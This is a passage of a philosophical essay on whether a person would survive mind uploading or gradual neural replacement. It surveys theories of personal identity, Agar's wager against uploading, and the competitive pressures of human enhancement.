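A patternist can reply that once we know the pattern has continued, there is no further fact about whether "you" continued with it. This position is consistent but awkward for Kurzweil, because he has treated the first-person question as the deepest of all.

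He imagined people scanning him while he slept and telling him in the morning that they no longer needed his old body. He said he might object. In his lecture slides, which The Kurzweil Library's *How Can We Possibly Tell If It’s Conscious?* (2002) reprints, he calls the copy "Ray 2" and says that Ray 2's survival "does not represent immortality for me". He then reasoned as follows:

1. The copy is not me, because I could still be here and might not even know about it.
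2. So if someone copies me and destroys the original, that is the end of me.
3. Replacing me a little at a time leads to the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so that must also be the end of me.
4. But my body replaces itself all the time anyway. Am I constantly turning into someone else?

Kurzweil remained a patternist, though he did not solve this puzzle. By 2012, according to Drozdek, he had decided that the copy was him after all: "It is just that there are now two of you."

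The third step is the weak one. If a crew replaces a ship's planks one by one over many years, most people would say that the ship survives. If the owner instead builds a replica and then burns the original, most would say that it doesn't, even though both cases end with one ship made of new wood. The two cases are equivalent only if the final arrangement matters and the history doesn't. A patternist might well believe that, but then he should not have said in the first step that the copy wasn't him.

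### An animal, a soul or a further fact

The philosopher Eric Olson thinks each of us is a living human animal. An animal is sitting in your chair, and it has a working brain, so it thinks. If you were something other than that animal, Olson argues, the chair would hold two thinkers, and you would have no way to know which one you were. On his view, you were once a fetus, and you would still exist if you fell into a permanent vegetative state. But nobody could upload you, because a scanner can't move an animal into a computer.

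Olson's view explains how we survive a change of atoms at least as well as patternism does, but its implications for transplants are much harder to accept. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, which holds most of your memories and personality, into another body, most people would expect you to go with it. Olson's view implies that you would stay in the original body without it.

Walker argues against all views that tie a person to a body. He imagines aliens telling you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and leave you less intelligent. They can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people he asked would rather the replica survived. He concludes that the replica contains more of what is essential to them.

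But they might have chosen the replica for someone else's sake. A mother might want her children to have a parent who remembers their whole lives, even if that parent isn't her. Walker tries to rule this out by stipulating that the choice is purely selfish. Yet a purely selfish person who believed she was an animal would presumably choose the stroke, so the example mostly persuades people who already lean toward his view.

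Other philosophers, including Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century and Richard Swinburne more recently, have held that a person has an indivisible soul, which a brain scan would miss. Walker notes that a believer in souls could still think a computer might have one, perhaps as a gift from God, but it wouldn't have come from the scan. A critic in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll. The comparison is partly fair, since Moravec himself wrote that a pattern that can move between machines exists apart from any of them. But unlike a soul, which can't be in two places, a pattern could be copied as often as engineers liked.

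One can also believe that identity is a further fact, beyond everything about a person's body and psychology, without believing in a soul. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) gives the example of a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half your brain with silicon. You might know exactly which memories and traits would remain, and still wonder whether you would be the one who woke up. It feels as though the answer must be yes or no. By contrast, whether England was the same nation after the Norman Conquest of 1066 depends partly on what we choose to mean by "same nation".

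Many people share this intuition, but it makes survival almost impossible to check. Some transhumanists, including Nick Bostrom, have suggested that a superintelligent AI could work out which procedures preserve identity. Weir replies that extra computing power wouldn't help, because the AI would have no data about souls or further facts. Engineers also have no equivalent of the God whom believers in an afterlife can trust to bring the right person through.

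### Two copies of one person

The duplication objection is the most serious problem for patternism. Suppose a scanner destroys the brain of a person, O, and technicians then start two perfect uploads, A and B, on separate computers. "Identical" here means one and the same thing, so identical twins, who are merely alike, don't count.

1. If A = O and B = O, then A = B, because two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other.
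2. But A and B are not identical. Someone could delete A and leave B running.
3. So A and B cannot both be O.
4. Neither has a better claim than the other to be O.
5. So neither of them is O.

Bernard Williams made this kind of objection famous in the 1950s with a story about two brothers who both seem to remember being Guy Fawkes. Walker observes that the copies could wake at the same instant in identical rooms, and there would be two of them even before their experiences diverged. So pointing out that the copies will soon have different experiences and become different people doesn't answer the objection.

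The objection also applies to a single upload. If the technicians had started only A, a patternist would say that you had survived. A is identical in both cases, so whether you survive seems to depend on whether somebody switched on another computer, possibly on another planet.

The law doesn't easily settle whether a replica is the same person as the original, because a rule that works well for one replica can be unjust or absurd for a hundred. Walker points out that if courts treated every replica as a new person, a murderer could escape responsibility by using a copying machine that destroyed the original. That is a good reason to hold a single replica responsible. But Drozdek asks whether every copy should go to jail when one of them commits a crime, and which of them would be married to the original's spouse.

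### Can patternists answer the objection?

Moravec replied that the message "I am not jelly", which he typed into his computer and which ended up in many printed books, was still only one message. In the same way, he argued, two new copies of a person are one person until they diverge. In his view, destroying one copy immediately would kill nobody, but destroying either after they had lived separately for a year would be murder. He admitted that it is as hard to say when the copies become two people as it is to say when a fetus becomes a person.

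Walker makes this idea more precise by separating types from tokens. A page may contain twenty printed examples, or tokens, of the word "the", but they all belong to one type. *Hamlet* is also a type, so the play survives in every good copy even though Shakespeare's manuscript is lost. Walker thinks bodily theories of identity are right about the token of a person, and psychological theories are right about the type. Uploading therefore destroys the token but preserves the type. Two uploads of the same person are two tokens of one type, which resolves the contradiction.

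This solves the logical problem, but I don't

 get to wake up tomorrow just because another token of my type does. Experiences belong to tokens. If somebody burns one copy of *Hamlet*, the play feels nothing, but if somebody hurts one of two uploads, that particular upload feels the pain. A person who is afraid of dying is a token too, and Walker agrees that this token doesn't survive. He thinks the sacrifice may still be worthwhile for the sake of immortality and enhancement, but it is a different token that will enjoy them.

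Michael Cerullo (2015) defends branching identity, the view that a person can divide and be both of the resulting people. Normally, if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. But after a person divides into A and B, A may be asleep while B is awake. Weir notes that defenders of branching must therefore either give up this very basic rule or treat people as types, as Walker does.

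David Lewis kept the rule by saying that there were two people all along. Before the scan they shared one body and one set of thoughts, like two roads that share a stretch before a fork. But this means that any number of people might be sharing your body now, because you might divide later. Derek Parfit, who wrote the most influential modern work on personal identity, found a further problem. If B crashes soon after the upload, one of Lewis's two people has died, although someone psychologically continuous with him lives on as A. Lewis conceded that in such a case a person can reasonably want only a continuous successor, not their own survival.

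In his closest continuer theory, published in 1981, Robert Nozick proposed that a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. He illustrated it with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who fled the Nazis. Suppose three members keep meeting in Istanbul and believe the others are dead. They seem to be the Vienna Circle until they learn that nine members have been meeting in America. Under Nozick's theory, the American group is the Vienna Circle because it continues the original group more closely.

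The theory works well for clubs, and it gives a sensible answer when the original person is still alive beside one copy. But if two uploads continue you equally well, neither is you. You would then have reason to hope that one of the computers failed to start, because you would survive as the other upload. Nobody minds if a club's survival depends on events elsewhere, because a club has no conscious experience.

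The table compares what these views imply if the scan destroys the original brain and the uploads are conscious.

| View | One upload | Two equal uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's pattern identity | You survive | Both are you until they diverge |
| Walker's types and tokens | Your type survives, but your token dies | Your type survives in two new tokens |
| Cerullo's branching identity | You survive | Both are you |
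| Lewis's shared stages | You survive | Two people existed all along, and both survive |
| Nozick's closest continuer | You survive if the upload is close enough | Neither is you |
| Olson's animal view | You die | You die |
| Soul or further fact | Nobody can tell | At most one is you |

Parfit accepted that neither of two equal uploads would be you, but denied that this was a disaster. "How can a double success be a failure?" he asked. If one upload is as good as ordinary survival, starting another can't make the outcome as bad as death. So identity can't be what matters. Parfit thought psychological continuity matters instead, and both uploads have it.

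He also argued from partial cases. If a person consists of continuities that come in degrees, then after a hemisphere upgrade we may have to decide how much continuity is enough to call someone "the same person". Any cutoff would be partly arbitrary, and it would be strange if something as important as life or death depended on it.

Parfit's answer is the most convincing of these because it keeps the ordinary logic of identity without requiring us to say which of several equal copies is you. But a patternist who accepts it has to give up the claim that you survive wherever your pattern continues, and can say at most that something worth caring about survives.

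### The identity dilemma

Weir argues that this leaves transhumanists in a dilemma. They usually want to become posthuman because they hope to escape death and enjoy a far better life, which assumes that their own survival matters a great deal. They usually think they can become posthuman because they believe a person consists of continuities that technology could preserve. But if Parfit is right, anyone who believes that should conclude that their own survival doesn't matter in itself.

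Defenders of the pattern view could go back to the idea that identity is a deep further fact. Survival would then matter as much as it seems to, but they would lose their reason for thinking that a person goes wherever the pattern goes.

This matters for Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which a blissful posthuman writes to a present-day reader and signs the letter "Your Possible Future Self". The signature is supposed to make the reader want that future for selfish reasons, and Weir thinks a follower of Parfit has no right to use it. Parfit thought his view made death look much less terrible. When he redescribed death as the end of certain connections between experiences, he wrote, "my death seems to disappear". That is hard to reconcile with the common transhumanist view that death is a great tragedy.

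One response is that survival can still matter even if Parfit's view of identity is correct. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but has never cared about six-sided solids with square faces. When the cube lover learns that these are the same thing, they should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, if survival turns out to be continuity, we should value continuity.

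Weir replies with the example of someone who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness. When they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz, they can reasonably stop valuing it. The disagreement is about whether we care about survival in the way Sosa's character cares about cubes, or only because we believe in something like magic. Many people who have never believed in souls still fear death, which somewhat supports Sosa's view, though evolution could have given us that fear whether or not it was rational.

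The best reply to Weir starts from the point that Parfit's view applies to everyone, whether or not they are uploaded. If Parfit is right, even the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow is connected to you only by continuities. A woman who accepts this still has reason to treat her cancer, save for her retirement and avoid a painful death, even though cancer treatment doesn't offer the deep survival she may once have believed in. An upload wouldn't offer it either, but if it really preserved the same continuities, she would have the same kind of reason to want it.

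Weir has a good answer to part of this. Parfit thought our concern for a future person should shrink as our psychological connections to that person weaken, so people who value continuity should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible. The reply therefore works best for an upload that wakes up with your memories, values and sense of humour, and much less well for a being a million times more intelligent that remembers your life about as well as you remember being two. Growing up also weakens these connections, and we don't think children should avoid it, but few of us would accept a change that large overnight.

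Transhumanists can also give up the selfish reason. Bostrom has written that we might be satisfied if parts of ourselves survived and flourished, even if we no longer counted as the same people. Weir would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than through a digital replica that isn't him, and many people would agree. But someone who mainly worries that humanity will lose control to AI can accept Bostrom's suggestion fairly easily. That worry is about whether the minds in charge will still have human values, and they could have them even if nobody alive today were among them.

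## Would you survive being uploaded or gradually replaced?

Someone who mainly wants human values to last can leave open whether they themselves would survive, but a patient choosing a procedure has to answer that question. Suppose a clinic offers three routes to an artificial brain to Ruth, a 70-year-old architect who hopes to keep working and to see her grandchildren grow up. Nobody can perform these procedures yet, but assume they all work perfectly as engineering, so her only worry is whether she will still be there afterwards.

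### Ruth's three options

In destructive scan-and-copy, the scan destroys Ruth's brain, and technicians then start the emulation. The upload's last memory is of the anaesthetist counting down. Nobody else claims to be Ruth, so her family may find it natural to treat the upload as her.

In non-destructive scan-and-copy, the scanner leaves Ruth's brain unharmed. She wakes in her own body, while an upload wakes in a computer, equally sure that it is Ruth. Susan Schneider discusses a fictional case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019). A man with an inoperable brain tumour pays for a scan, expecting to wake up cured in an android body. He wakes in the scanner, still ill. The android takes over his legal identity, and he has to spend the rest of his life on the moon.

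*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes gradual replacement, in which tiny robots each attach to a neuron, learn how it behaves and take over its work. Ruth might sit up and read while this happened. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) calculates that finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Ruth would end up with an artificial brain in her own head. In another version, her head would instead contain transmitters connecting her body to a computer elsewhere.

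The table shows what the main theories of identity imply for Ruth, assuming that artificial brains can be conscious and that her new brain stays in her head after gradual replacement.

| What Ruth needs in order to survive | Destructive scan-and-copy | Non-destructive scan-and-copy | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, however caused | She survives as the upload | Both have a claim to be her | She survives |
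| To be the closest continuer | She survives as the upload | She is the woman in the bed | She survives |
| A continuing brain, of any material | She dies | She is the woman in the bed | She survives |
| A living human body | She dies | She is the woman in the bed | She survives if her body stays alive |
| Living brain tissue | She dies | She is the woman in the bed | She dies |

Gradual replacement looks safest, since it is death only on the last view. Chalmers is inclined to think people could survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. One reason for his doubt is the case where the original Ruth is still alive in the bed. If the upload isn't Ruth then, it is hard to see how killing the original could make it her.

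### Would her experience fade away?

Gradual replacement would be no use to Ruth if her consciousness disappeared along the way. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that it would not. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. His argument runs as follows:

1. Replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain gets the same signals as before, so the person behaves in the same way.
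2. Repeat this until the whole brain is silicon. The person's behaviour never changes.
3. Suppose the silicon brain has no experiences. Then experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded during the replacements.
4. If it vanished suddenly, changing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a person's whole experience on and off. No known law of nature has a break like that.
5. If it faded, some people partway through would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything they experienced.
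6. Both possibilities are implausible, so experience probably stays throughout.

Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, who is halfway through the process. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms and may complain about the noise, but he sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. He reasons soundly but can't discover his mistake.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton's syndrome, for example, patients who have lost their sight through brain damage insist they can see. Chalmers has a fair answer, because these patients walk into furniture, while Joe functions perfectly.

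A harder objection is that Joe's chips would make him say and believe the same things whatever he experienced. Someone who already distrusts a silicon brain's claim to be conscious has no obvious reason to trust Joe's. We believe rational people usually know what they are experiencing, but we learned this from people with ordinary brains. Chalmers presents the argument as a case for plausibility rather than a proof, which seems right, since it makes fading look strange but doesn't rule it out.

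The argument also assumes that chips could do everything neurons do. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle would hold even if the laws of nature allowed only living tissue to have the right organization. The clinic could then never finish replacing Ruth's brain with chips.

Even if experience continues, it might be somebody else's. Chalmers accepts that an exact twin would have experiences just like his own, but he would still be dead if he were killed and the twin spared. The physicist Mark Gubrud makes a related objection to Hans Moravec's version of gradual replacement, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain a few cells at a time and the patient feels no difference. Gubrud argues that this doesn't show the patient survives, because you wouldn't feel a difference either if a bomb destroyed your brain faster than nerve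 signals travel.

### Does the speed of replacement matter?

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan would accept gradual replacement. Wiley and Koene think this is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures produce exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and connect them through a third procedure, instant replacement:

1. In instant replacement, artificial neurons settle beside the natural ones, learn their behaviour, and all take over at the flip of a switch.
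2. Destructive scan-and-copy produces the same brain, but further from the original.
3. Distance shouldn't matter. Even in instant replacement, each artificial neuron is between a hundredth and a tenth of a millimetre from the one it replaces. If a longer distance could kill Ruth, there would have to be either an exact cutoff or a range of distances that produced blends, such as a person who was 30 percent Ruth and 70 percent someone new.
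4. Speed shouldn't matter either. Otherwise, replacing slightly more neurons per second would at some point turn survival into death, or produce another blend.
5. So Ruth survives all three procedures or none of them.

Wiley and Koene prefer to conclude that she survives them all. They also say that the tiny distances in replacing a whole brain add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres, but this proves very little. If 60,000 people in a stadium each move half a metre to the next seat, their movements add up to 30 kilometres, but each person has moved only half a metre.

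The obvious reply is that small differences can add up. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough of them leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees the two ends of that series differ, whereas people dispute whether the ends differ in the case of uploading. This is a good answer unless there is an independent reason to think they do.

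Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that trees and cars, like a ship whose crew replaces its planks over many years, survive the gradual replacement of their parts but not the loss of all of them at once. Weber explains the difference through immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. A new part becomes an established part of the object after it has worked there for a while. If most parts are established at every stage, the old object keeps causing its own continuation.

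Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. After ten units of time, 97 of the parts are established if one part has been replaced per unit, 85 if five have, and 70 if ten have. The pattern behind these figures is

share of new parts = time to establish a part ÷ time to replace the whole object.

If Ruth's artificial neurons took a day to become established, a 100-day procedure would keep 99 percent of her brain established throughout, while a two-day procedure would keep only half. With instant replacement or a scan, every part would be new at the moment of the switch. Weber therefore thinks Ruth could reasonably accept gradual replacement but refuse instant replacement and scanning.

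Nobody can say exactly what it means for an artificial neuron to become established, or how long that takes. Suppose the artificial neurons shared the work with the natural ones for a month, and then the clinic switched off all the natural ones at once. On Weber's account, the artificial neurons would be established by then, so Ruth might survive despite the sudden last step. If so, speed matters only because a hurried procedure gives the new neurons too little time to become part of the old brain.

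Weber admits that his view requires either a precise cutoff or borderline cases of survival. He points out that we already have this problem with trees and cars, but grants that borderline survival is much harder to accept in our own case.

The main disagreement is about what kind of causal link Ruth needs to survive. Her old brain does help cause the state of a scanned copy, because technicians build the copy from the scan. Weber assumes that the link must run through a continuing brain, and someone who thinks any reliable link is enough has no reason to agree. He has shown that preferring gradual replacement is not a fallacy, but he doesn't claim to have proved that anyone would survive it.

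### The fax machine and the soul

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021), the philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues that uploading a mind would work like sending a fax. A fax machine sends instructions that another machine uses to print a new page, while the original page stays where it was. Similarly, if technicians send the information in a person's brain to a computer, they send the person only if the person is that information.

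Goldwater argues that a novel or a play such as *Hamlet* survives in any good copy, whereas a painting is lost if its canvas burns, however good the photographs are. If people are like novels, there could be as many Ruths as there are copies, and none would be the original. Goldwater does not decide whether they are, but he points out that most theories of identity treat a person as a particular thing, more like a painting.

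Wiley and Koene compare people to books and songs. But Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, object that a program, like an equation, is abstract and exists outside space and time. Ruth, by contrast, has a location, time passes for her, and her thoughts make her pick up a pencil. A patternist can reply that a running program has effects too, but each running program is a particular event on a particular machine, which again raises the question of whether a second run is the same Ruth.

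Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and transhumanist, told Gubrud that he would love to be uploaded, but he argued at a transhumanist conference that it would not work. He argued that people who hope to "transfer" a mind treat it as a soul, while claiming to believe that only physical things exist. After a scan there is a brain, or what remains of one, and a new machine that resembles it. To believe that Ruth has moved from the brain to the machine, we seem to need something that passed between them.

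This is a fair criticism of Moravec, who wrote of a mind being "removed from the brain and transferred to a machine". Wiley and Koene avoid that language by denying that minds have locations at all, so nothing has to move. But they do so by describing minds as nonphysical things that brains instantiate, and they acknowledge that some readers may find this dualistic. A more cautious patternist could drop the talk of transfer and say that the second machine continues Ruth's mental life in the way that matters. Hopkins's charge doesn't refute that position, though it does make uploading sound much less like moving from one place to another.

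Goldwater thinks gradual replacement is not uploading. According to him, Chalmers imagines replacing 1 percent of a man's brain each month for 100 months, argues that the man would survive, and then speeds the process up until it becomes an instant upload. Goldwater replies that replacing every fibre of a page, at any speed, would not fax it to anyone. His argument therefore does not rule out that Ruth could survive gradual replacement.

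But it would leave her with a mechanical brain, which is less than transhumanists usually hope for. Engineers might speed it up or add to it. Keeping a backup or travelling by radio would mean sending information to another machine, so each would raise the fax problem again.

### Could enhancement end a life without anyone noticing?

Schneider warns that radical enhancement might kill people without anyone noticing, and this could happen in two ways. Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that is about to sell "Merge", a bundle of enhancements that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The customer might lose consciousness because the new hardware can't support it. Or the changes might be so great that the mind at the end, though conscious, belongs to someone else. Either failure could go unnoticed, because an unconscious machine that behaved like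 the customer would insist it was fine, and a new person with the customer's memories would probably be happy with the result.

The worry about too much change seems to apply to growing up as well, since hardly anyone would survive childhood if a large amount of change were enough to kill them. It also seems to apply to hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove half of a person's brain to treat epilepsy. Wiley and Koene observe that families and doctors still say the patient survived.

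Schneider can answer in two ways. If survival depends on brain tissue, Ruth survives from five to 70 because she keeps the same living brain, but Merge would kill her however slowly it worked. If survival depends on a chain of small psychological changes, Ruth survives growing up, and she might survive Merge if it took five years but not if it happened overnight. So Schneider's warning counts against ordinary change only if it is solely about how different a person eventually becomes, rather than about sudden changes or new materials.

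Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They provisionally advise people to avoid enhancements that replace parts of the brain and to prefer biological enhancements. This is sensible for someone worried that survival depends on what the brain is made of, but a drug or gene therapy that rewrote Ruth's personality in a week could also break psychological continuity.

### What philosophers think

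In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether mind uploading, described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", is survival or death. About 27 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 54 percent accepted or leaned towards death. The others gave different answers or were undecided.

Respondents weren't told whether the replacement was gradual, so we can't tell how many philosophers would agree with Weber. In the same survey, about 35 percent said that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter, and about 40 percent said that the person would die. Some philosophers therefore seem to object to the digital brain more than to the copying. These results don't settle who is right, but they suggest that Ruth shouldn't be very confident of surviving.

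### Agar's wager

Ruth might not need to settle the philosophy before choosing. Pascal argued that people unsure about God should bet on belief, because they could gain an eternity in paradise. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) makes a similar argument, which he calls Searle's Wager, against uploading.

The name comes from John Searle, who defended his doubts about conscious computers by imagining himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following an English rule book for matching symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thought computers were in the same position. Agar's table, applied to Ruth, looks like this:

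| | Searle is wrong, and the upload is conscious | Searle is right, and the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth declines | She lives, with enhancements that keep her brain intact, but misses greater ones | She lives, with the same enhancements, and avoids death |
| Ruth uploads and destroys her brain | She lives much longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | She dies, and an unconscious machine replaces her |

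Agar argues that Ruth should decline even if she is 80 percent sure that Searle is wrong. Whether this follows depends on how much better the uploaded life would be. Let *D* be the value of her life if she declines, *U* the value of her life as a successful upload and *p* her chance of surviving, with death worth zero. Uploading has the higher expected value when

*p* × *U* > *D*.

At 80 percent, the uploaded life needs to be worth only 1.25 times as much as the other life. Kurzweil promises far more than that, so Agar has to show that the extra benefits would matter little to Ruth.

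He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people prefer the first, because the larger prize wouldn't improve their lives a hundred times as much. In the same way, modest enhancements might already give Ruth most of what she wants, such as a longer life, better health and new languages. Radical enhancement could even work against her present wishes, because she might still be able to look after her grandchildren but stop caring about them.

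The point about her grandchildren is strong, but the lottery comparison is weaker because Ruth's chance of winning is four in five, not one in a thousand. Many healthy people would still refuse a 20 percent risk of immediate death, however large the prize. They would be less cautious if they were already dying, and Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer, who has little to lose.

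He expects such cases to be rare because he thinks medicine will probably defeat ageing before anyone can upload a mind. That prediction is uncertain, and the wager is much less persuasive if it is wrong. If Ruth can expect 15 more years at best, an 80 percent chance of several centuries of life may be worth the risk.

Agar's table also leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but isn't Ruth. Including it strengthens his case. If she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the upload will be conscious and a 60 percent chance that a conscious upload would be her, her chance of survival is 48 percent. Her life as an upload would then have to be worth more than twice as much as her life without uploading. Among philosophers who chose either survival or death, about one in three chose survival. If she crudely took that as her chance, life as an upload would have to be worth about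 three times as much.

Agar's table treats declining to upload as the safe choice, but it could be less safe if many others accept. Agar himself doubts that unenhanced people could live securely beside uploads whose powers keep growing. If he is right, Ruth's life could get much worse as more people upload.

The wager applies to gradual replacement when electronics take over from the biological brain as the main support for Ruth's mind. Agar thinks she might reasonably replace outlying parts of her brain, such as those that process vision, and stop well before then. While she is healthy she can also wait, because she can still choose uploading later but can't undo a destructive scan. Waiting makes most sense if she might learn something useful in the meantime.

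### What an experiment could settle

Experiments could show whether artificial neurons work as well as natural ones and whether patients keep their memories and character. They might also show that some chips fail to support consciousness. If doctors replaced part of Ruth's visual system and she complained that colours had gone grey, they would have good reason to stop.

But if she reported no change, they would learn much less. A chip that sends exactly the same signals as the tissue it replaced will lead her to give the same reports, whether or not her experience has changed. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the part of a patient's brain that does arithmetic, keeping the original tissue safe, and asking her to multiply 5 by 5. The answer 25 would come to mind whether the implant had been thinking or had just calculated the answer and passed it to the conscious part of her brain, and she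 couldn't easily tell which had happened.

Asking uploads whether they are conscious wouldn't settle the matter either, since Searle would expect an unconscious machine to say yes too. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who have had partial replacements and behave normally, few will doubt that uploads are conscious. He is probably right about how people will react, but their belief could be mistaken.

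Brain science might help indirectly. If researchers found that consciousness in ordinary brains depends on a particular physical process, engineers could check whether their chips reproduced it. Philosophers could still argue about whether some other process could also produce consciousness, but Ruth would have a better reason to raise or lower her estimate of how likely Searle is to be right.

No experiment could show whether a conscious upload was the same person as the original. Wiley and Koene note that if identity did depend on the speed of replacement, nobody could detect the connection. They conclude that we should prefer the simpler theory, in which speed doesn't matter. Weber replies that it is more complicated to treat people differently from trees and cars. Both sides can still test their theories against other cases and look for inconsistencies.

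Gradual replacement has one practical advantage, whichever view of identity is right. If Ruth notices something wrong after the clinic has replaced 5 percent of her neurons, it can stop with most of her brain intact. This protects her against faults she can notice, but not against the loss Schneider fears, which she wouldn't notice.

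## Could anyone refuse enhancement once others accept it?

Ruth, the architect deciding whether to upload, might conclude that the risk to her survival is too great. Refusing does her little harm while few other people accept. But if rival architects took up enhancements that let them design a hospital in an afternoon, she would lose her clients, though nobody had forced her to do anything. According to the competition argument, AI will put people in this position, but enhanced people could too.

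### An arms race between parents

Tall people earn more than average, and tall men are more likely to be married, but they have these advantages only because other people are shorter. In *Enhancement and Equality*, Bognar (2012) imagines a prenatal therapy that makes children grow taller. If one couple buys it, their child gets ahead, but if every couple buys it, they all pay and no child gets ahead.

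The table shows the choice facing two couples, with couple A's payoff first.

| | Couple B refrains | Couple B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Couple A refrains | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Couple A enhances | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Bognar's numbers make sense if each couple starts with 1, loses 1 for the therapy, gains 2 for having the taller child, and loses 2 for having the shorter child.

Couple A does better by enhancing, whatever couple B does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B refrains, and 0 instead of −1 if B enhances. Couple B reasons the same way, so both enhance and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that the race is pointless doesn't help, because whichever couple drops out has the shorter child. Poor families suffer most, since the same price takes a larger share of their income.

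Now suppose the therapy raises intelligence instead, and two enhanced children who grow up to work together achieve things worth an extra 3 to each. Only the bottom right outcome changes, from 0, 0 to 3, 3. Both couples still choose enhancement, but now they end up better off than if neither had. With these numbers, enhancement benefits everyone who has it as long as the extra benefit is greater than 1.

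But a couple that refuses while the other couple enhances still gets −1. A society could be right to welcome an enhancement that leaves the people who refuse it worse off than before. People can refuse without ending up worse off only if the benefits also reach those who aren't enhanced.

### Buchanan's reply

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks unenhanced people would often benefit from other people's enhancements. He argues that the enhancements most likely to spread are those that make people more productive, by which he means better at using what they have to create things they value. In his view, critics wrongly treat enhancement as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. For example, an unenhanced patient could take a drug that an enhanced chemist discovered.

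Some enhancements also become more valuable as more people have them. In an interview excerpted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), Buchanan points out that the only person who could read would have some advantages, but would live in a much poorer world than ours, where billions of people can. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar point about education. A degree is positional when it gets you a job at someone else's expense, but education also makes workers more productive and may make them better citizens.

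Buchanan is right that intelligence differs from height, because one person's greater intelligence can also benefit others. Bognar accepts this, but replies that a good's positional value, which comes from having more of it than other people, can still outweigh the shared benefits, and that nobody can know which is larger before the technology exists.

Literacy also shows how refusal gets harder. When few people could read, a farmer who couldn't read lost very little. Today an adult who can't read struggles to find work or understand a lease. Mass literacy made almost everyone better off and made illiteracy a serious handicap. Few people object to this, because learning to read is safe and most states teach it for free, but brain surgery would be much harder to make normal.

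### Out of date at 35

So far the enhancement has been something people either have or lack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, considers enhancements that keep improving at roughly the pace of phones and cameras, so that the best available model looks clunky within five years and embarrassing within ten. His argument goes like this:

1. Enhancements improve quickly and go on improving.
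2. People can't upgrade some of the most powerful ones.
3. So people with those enhancements soon fall behind others only a few years younger.
4. Each person still has reason to enhance, because those who don't will be even further behind.
5. Yet the same people might reasonably prefer a world in which nobody could have these enhancements.

Suppose genetic enhancement adds 10 IQ points to a child born in 2050, and 2 more for each later birth year. A child born in 2060 gets 30 points. When Maya, born in 2050, is 35, the 25-year-olds applying for her job have a 20-point advantage over her. Her parents could have waited until 2055 for a child with 20 points, but that child would have had the same problem five years later, and parents who always wait for a better enhancement never have a child.

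Sparrow thinks people in such a society would be at their peak, relative to others, for two or three years in their early twenties, instead of the 20 or 30 years they get now. They would work frantically during those years, then spend the rest of their lives watching younger people overtake them. Longer lives would make this worse, because people would spend more years out of date. Maya might also regret a choice that her parents couldn't undo.

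This can happen even if nobody wants to beat anyone else. Maya's parents might have wanted her to have a good memory purely for its own sake, but she would still have to compete with people who had better ones.

### Which enhancements can people upgrade?

The argument doesn't work for drugs that people can swap for better ones or an exoskeleton they can take off. It doesn't work for AI tools on a phone either, since people can usually download the newest model.

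It works best for genes. Once parents have chosen an embryo, the child can't benefit from a better genetic score that comes out the following year. She could still take a drug or use a new device, but the genetic part of her advantage would not change.

Implants are somewhere in between. Sparrow warns that surgery can leave scar tissue or remove something a later device needs, and that some implants may work only if the brain grows up with them. Doctors give cochlear implants to deaf children as early as possible for this reason. His example is a person with a USB port in the neck who damages the nerves needed for an upgrade to FireWire, then a rival connector. FireWire has since almost disappeared while USB is everywhere, so that person would have been better off without the upgrade. In 2020 Neuralink displayed a healthy pig whose implant had been removed, which is encouraging, but people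 would need to replace theirs many times over several decades.

Cost could also prevent upgrades. Each enhancement may get cheaper over time while the newest stays expensive, so someone who spends their savings on one may never afford another. If the state paid, it would have to upgrade the whole population every few years.

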